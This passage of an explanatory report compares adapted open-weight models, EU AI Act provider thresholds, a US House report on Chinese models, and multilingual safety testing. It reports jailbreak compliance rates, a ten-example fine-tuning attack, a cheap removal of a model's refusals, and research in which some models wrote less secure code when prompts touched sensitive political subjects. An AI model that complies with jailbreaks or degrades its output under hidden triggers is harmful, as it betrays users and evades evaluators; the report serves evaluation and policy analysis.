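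vgaraujov blames catastrophic forgetting for the losses, but that is only one possible cause. The comparison model was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, as vgaraujov, in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, makes clear. That model had Meta's extensive post-training, and Latam-GPT had only CENIA's. Some of the gap may therefore come from weaker post-training. Tests of Meta's base model, and of Latam-GPT before its fine-tuning, would help to separate the two causes.

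The modest cultural gain should also be treated with some caution, because CHOCLO comes from the same project as the model and may cover the same subjects as its training text. Still, two newer and smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, scored only 31.3% and 27.1% on CHOCLO, though they easily beat Latam-GPT on general reasoning. vgaraujov suggests that the regional data may stay useful for longer than the model, since a search tool could supply the same facts to any newer model.

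Keeping a regional model current requires steady funding. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* argues that Latin America's independence in AI depends on the political will to invest for the long term.

### Apertus, trained from scratch

EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre built Apertus. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes 8B and 70B models trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. The developers filtered personal and toxic content and left out pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. They also published the training code, data-preparation scripts and intermediate versions of the models, so outsiders can check where a behaviour came from, which builders who start from ordinary open weights cannot offer.

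Training from scratch did not make Apertus unusually safe. The 70B model complied with 10.3% of direct harmful requests in HarmBench, compared with 24.7% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 11.6% for Qwen3-32B. When the requests used jailbreaks written by people, the rates were 36.2% for Apertus, 41.6% for Llama and 12.1% for Qwen. Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose not to try to make the model resist jailbreaks, because anyone with the weights can remove that resistance. They leave that protection to whoever runs the model.

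They also ran a safety benchmark in 12 languages, including Arabic, Korean and Serbian, and the 70B model's scores were broadly similar across them. But the post-training data covered 149 languages, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not test them all. The 12 don't include German, French, Italian or Romansh, so a Swiss hospital would have to test the model in its own patients' languages.

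### Composer 2, built on Kimi

Composer 2 is a programming model that Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, built from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights from China's Moonshot AI. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Chan, Shalaby and colleagues, 2026) compares three possible starting models, all Chinese. The team preferred Kimi because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on their systems. DeepSeek V3.2 did better on two of the three tests but had much less knowledge of programming libraries.

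Anysphere then continued pretraining Kimi on mostly code and trained it with reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The rewards covered style and communication as well as correct code, so the company chose some of the model's habits. On Anysphere's own benchmark, Kimi solved 36.0% of the tasks and Composer 2 solved 61.3%. On a public set of programming problems, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, only slightly above the 73.0% that Moonshot reported for Kimi.

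The report's behaviour tests cover matters such as vague instructions, interruptions and unrequested code edits, but not harmful compliance or political censorship. Refusals appear only in competitors' scores, where Chan and colleagues counted a few tasks blocked by OpenAI's filters as failures. Kimi's political norms may have survived, since reinforcement learning tends to preserve earlier behaviour, or the heavy retraining may have changed them. Those norms may matter little while the model writes code, but more if Anysphere uses it for a general assistant.

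### Who answers for an adapted model in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the organisation that develops it and releases it in the EU, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

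Someone who modifies another organisation's model can also become a provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The modifier then has duties only for the change, such as documenting the new training data. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Commission can revise the threshold, so a developer close to it should check the current text.

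Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token. If the number of weights $N$ stays the same, the comparison depends only on the amount of text $D$:

$$\frac{C_{\text{change}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{6 N D_{\text{new}}}{6 N D_{\text{original}}} = \frac{D_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{original}}}$$

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. Latam-GPT's 297 billion tokens are about 2% of that. CENIA would need about 5 trillion to reach the one-third threshold.

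The answer can change if the original maker keeps its figures secret. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the guidelines then set the threshold at a third of $10^{23}$ calculations, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. Latam-GPT's continued pretraining took about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$, so it would have exceeded that threshold if nobody could estimate Meta's figure.

Composer 2 may well cross this threshold. A Cursor executive said in March 2026 that Kimi accounted for about a quarter of the computing power behind the finished model. If so, Anysphere used about three times as much computing power for its own training as went into Kimi, and would probably count as a provider in the EU.

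Below the threshold, the original maker remains the provider of the model, but the hospital is responsible for any system it builds with the model. For example, the Act classes emergency triage as high-risk, so a hospital that puts its own triage tool into service takes on a provider's duties for that tool, however little it trained the model. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties, so the hospital has to check when they apply.

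The computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the modification changes its safety. A compute threshold covers large and mostly harmless projects but misses modifications that use little compute and do serious damage, such as the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which spread because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairs argue that models are harder to trace because a company can download, adapt and rename them.

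Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites a report that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model website over the previous year. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash has made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures don't show this kind of dependence.

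The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to fund an American open-weight effort (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product. Composer 2 is a good argument for such a list, since the public learned that it was built on Kimi only after an independent developer noticed.

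On the other side, Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, questioned whether a ban on such models makes sense. "These are raw materials. It's software," she told Semafor. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

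DoorDash's evidence weakens the comparison with Huawei. The company told the committees that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months, but that it could move most of its other uses to other models almost immediately (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). The think tank CNAS (2026) shares the longer-term worry that companies will come to rely on new Chinese models, which Beijing could cut off.

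Retraining can change a model a great deal, in line with the raw-material argument, as experiments on removing censorship have shown. But it only helps if somebody does it and checks the result. The committees also cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. An ordinary programming test would miss a fault that appears only with such prompts.

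Retraining can remove useful behaviour just as easily. According to the House report, researchers spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. This is a drawback of any open-weight model with dangerous abilities, wherever it comes from.

Builders who wanted to avoid Chinese weights had alternatives by late 2026. American options included Nvidia's Nemotron 3, Google's Gemma 4, and Inkling, which Semafor calls the largest American open model. The European models Apertus and EuroLLM had openly documented training. According to the House report, the best American open model ranked only tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. That gap may not matter for a small local project, though. Gemma 4 31B beat a slightly smaller Chinese model, Qwen3.6 27B, in vgaraujov's tests of general reasoning and Latin American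 culture.

### Testing the finished model

Because a derived model keeps some behaviour and loses the rest, its builder can't rely on the original maker's safety results. The builder has to test the version people will use, in their languages, and preferably run the same tests on the starting model to see what changed.

A reliable test takes a lot of answers. Suppose a hospital sends a model $n$ harmful requests in one language and it refuses them all. The highest rate of harmful compliance $p$ that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, comes from

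$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test could still comply with such requests about 1% of the time. Running the test in seven languages produces 2,100 answers, which would take 70 hours to read at two minutes each. Checking whether the model also refuses harmless requests adds more reading.

Automatic judges save time, but they are less reliable in many of the languages where the builder most needs them. Translated English tests can miss local slang, laws and insults. The SEA-HELM team involves native speakers in planning and writing its tests, and runs each model eight times because answers vary. Few hospitals have the resources to do the same, so a shared national or regional set of tests would probably help more of them than another adapted model.

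A model can also score well on a careless test for the wrong reasons. Tuan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B for Vietnamese finance in *Evaluating Sovereign Enterprise Language Models with Ontology-Guided Distillation and Contextuality Auditing*. The model used at least one expected term in 36 of 40 answers, the same as GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting. But copying out the question would have scored 26, so the result shows little about whether the model understood finance or whether the training helped.

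A builder can reuse its data and test questions whenever it changes the starting model, but it has to run the tests again. AI Singapore has used Qwen3, Qwen3.6 and Nemotron 3 since late 2025, and each came with different facts, refusals and political norms.
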